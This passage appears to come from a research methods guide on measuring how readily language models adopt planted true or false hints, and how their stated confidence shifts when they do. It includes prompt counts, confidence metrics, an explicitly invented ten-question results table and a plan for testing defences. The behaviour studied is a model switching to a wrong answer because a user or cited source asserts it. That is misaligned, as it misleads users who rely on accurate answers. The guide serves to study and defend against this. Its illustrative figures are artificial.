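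The strength and source of the true and false hints should vary independently. Two strengths ("I vaguely remember" and "I am certain") and three sources (the user, a textbook and Wikipedia) make six combinations for each. At 15 prompts per question, 200 questions require 3,000 prompts. Measuring consistency-based confidence with ten answers to each prompt takes 30,000 calls. A smaller test could use two hint wordings and fewer repeats.

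Requests for stated confidence should come in a separate call after the answer, because they can change the answer. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that asking for confidence along with the answer made models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. Kanaan and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction, as harmful actions rose by 15 points on average when they left out the credibility rating. Some prompts should therefore include no confidence request.

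For each hinted prompt, the researcher records the model's final answer, its confidence in that answer, and its confidence under the hint in the answer it gave to the clean prompt. The researcher also needs to count separately the switches to a wrong answer other than the planted one and the questions where the clean answer already matched the planted one.

The results below are invented. They cover ten questions, and each final answer has a confidence of either 0.6 or 0.9. Where the model changed its answer, the original answer kept a confidence of 0.30 if the new answer had 0.6, and 0.05 if the new answer had 0.9. None of the clean answers matched the planted one. The ECE calculation uses one bin for each confidence value.

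| Version | Accuracy | Changed to the hinted answer | Confidence in original answer | Confidence in final answer | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70% | n/a | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Reworded | 70% | n/a | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Neutral hint | 60% | n/a | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| True hint, textbook | 80% | 1 of 3 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
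| False hint, "I think" | 60% | 2 of 10 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| False hint, textbook | 40% | 5 of 10 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

The model has the same accuracy, final confidence, ECE, AUROC and Brier score after the neutral hint as after the weak false hint. Only adoption and the confidence in the original answer differ. After the neutral hint, the model changed one right answer to a wrong one that nobody had suggested, while after the weak false hint it adopted two planted answers.

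The false textbook hint did far more damage, but average confidence in the final answer rose only from 0.78 to 0.81. Confidence in the original answer fell from 0.78 to 0.44. The AUROC was 0.33, so wrong answers now tended to have higher confidence than right ones.

Ten questions are far too few for a real test. With 200 questions, an adoption rate of 20% has a standard error of about three percentage points. The reworded version shows how much the scores move without any hint, so differences between the other rows that are smaller than this are not worth interpreting.

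To test a defence, the researcher reruns every version with the defence on, using the same questions and planted answers. A good defence makes the model adopt fewer false hints, or at least lowers its confidence in the false answers it still adopts, while keeping most of the accuracy gain from true hints.
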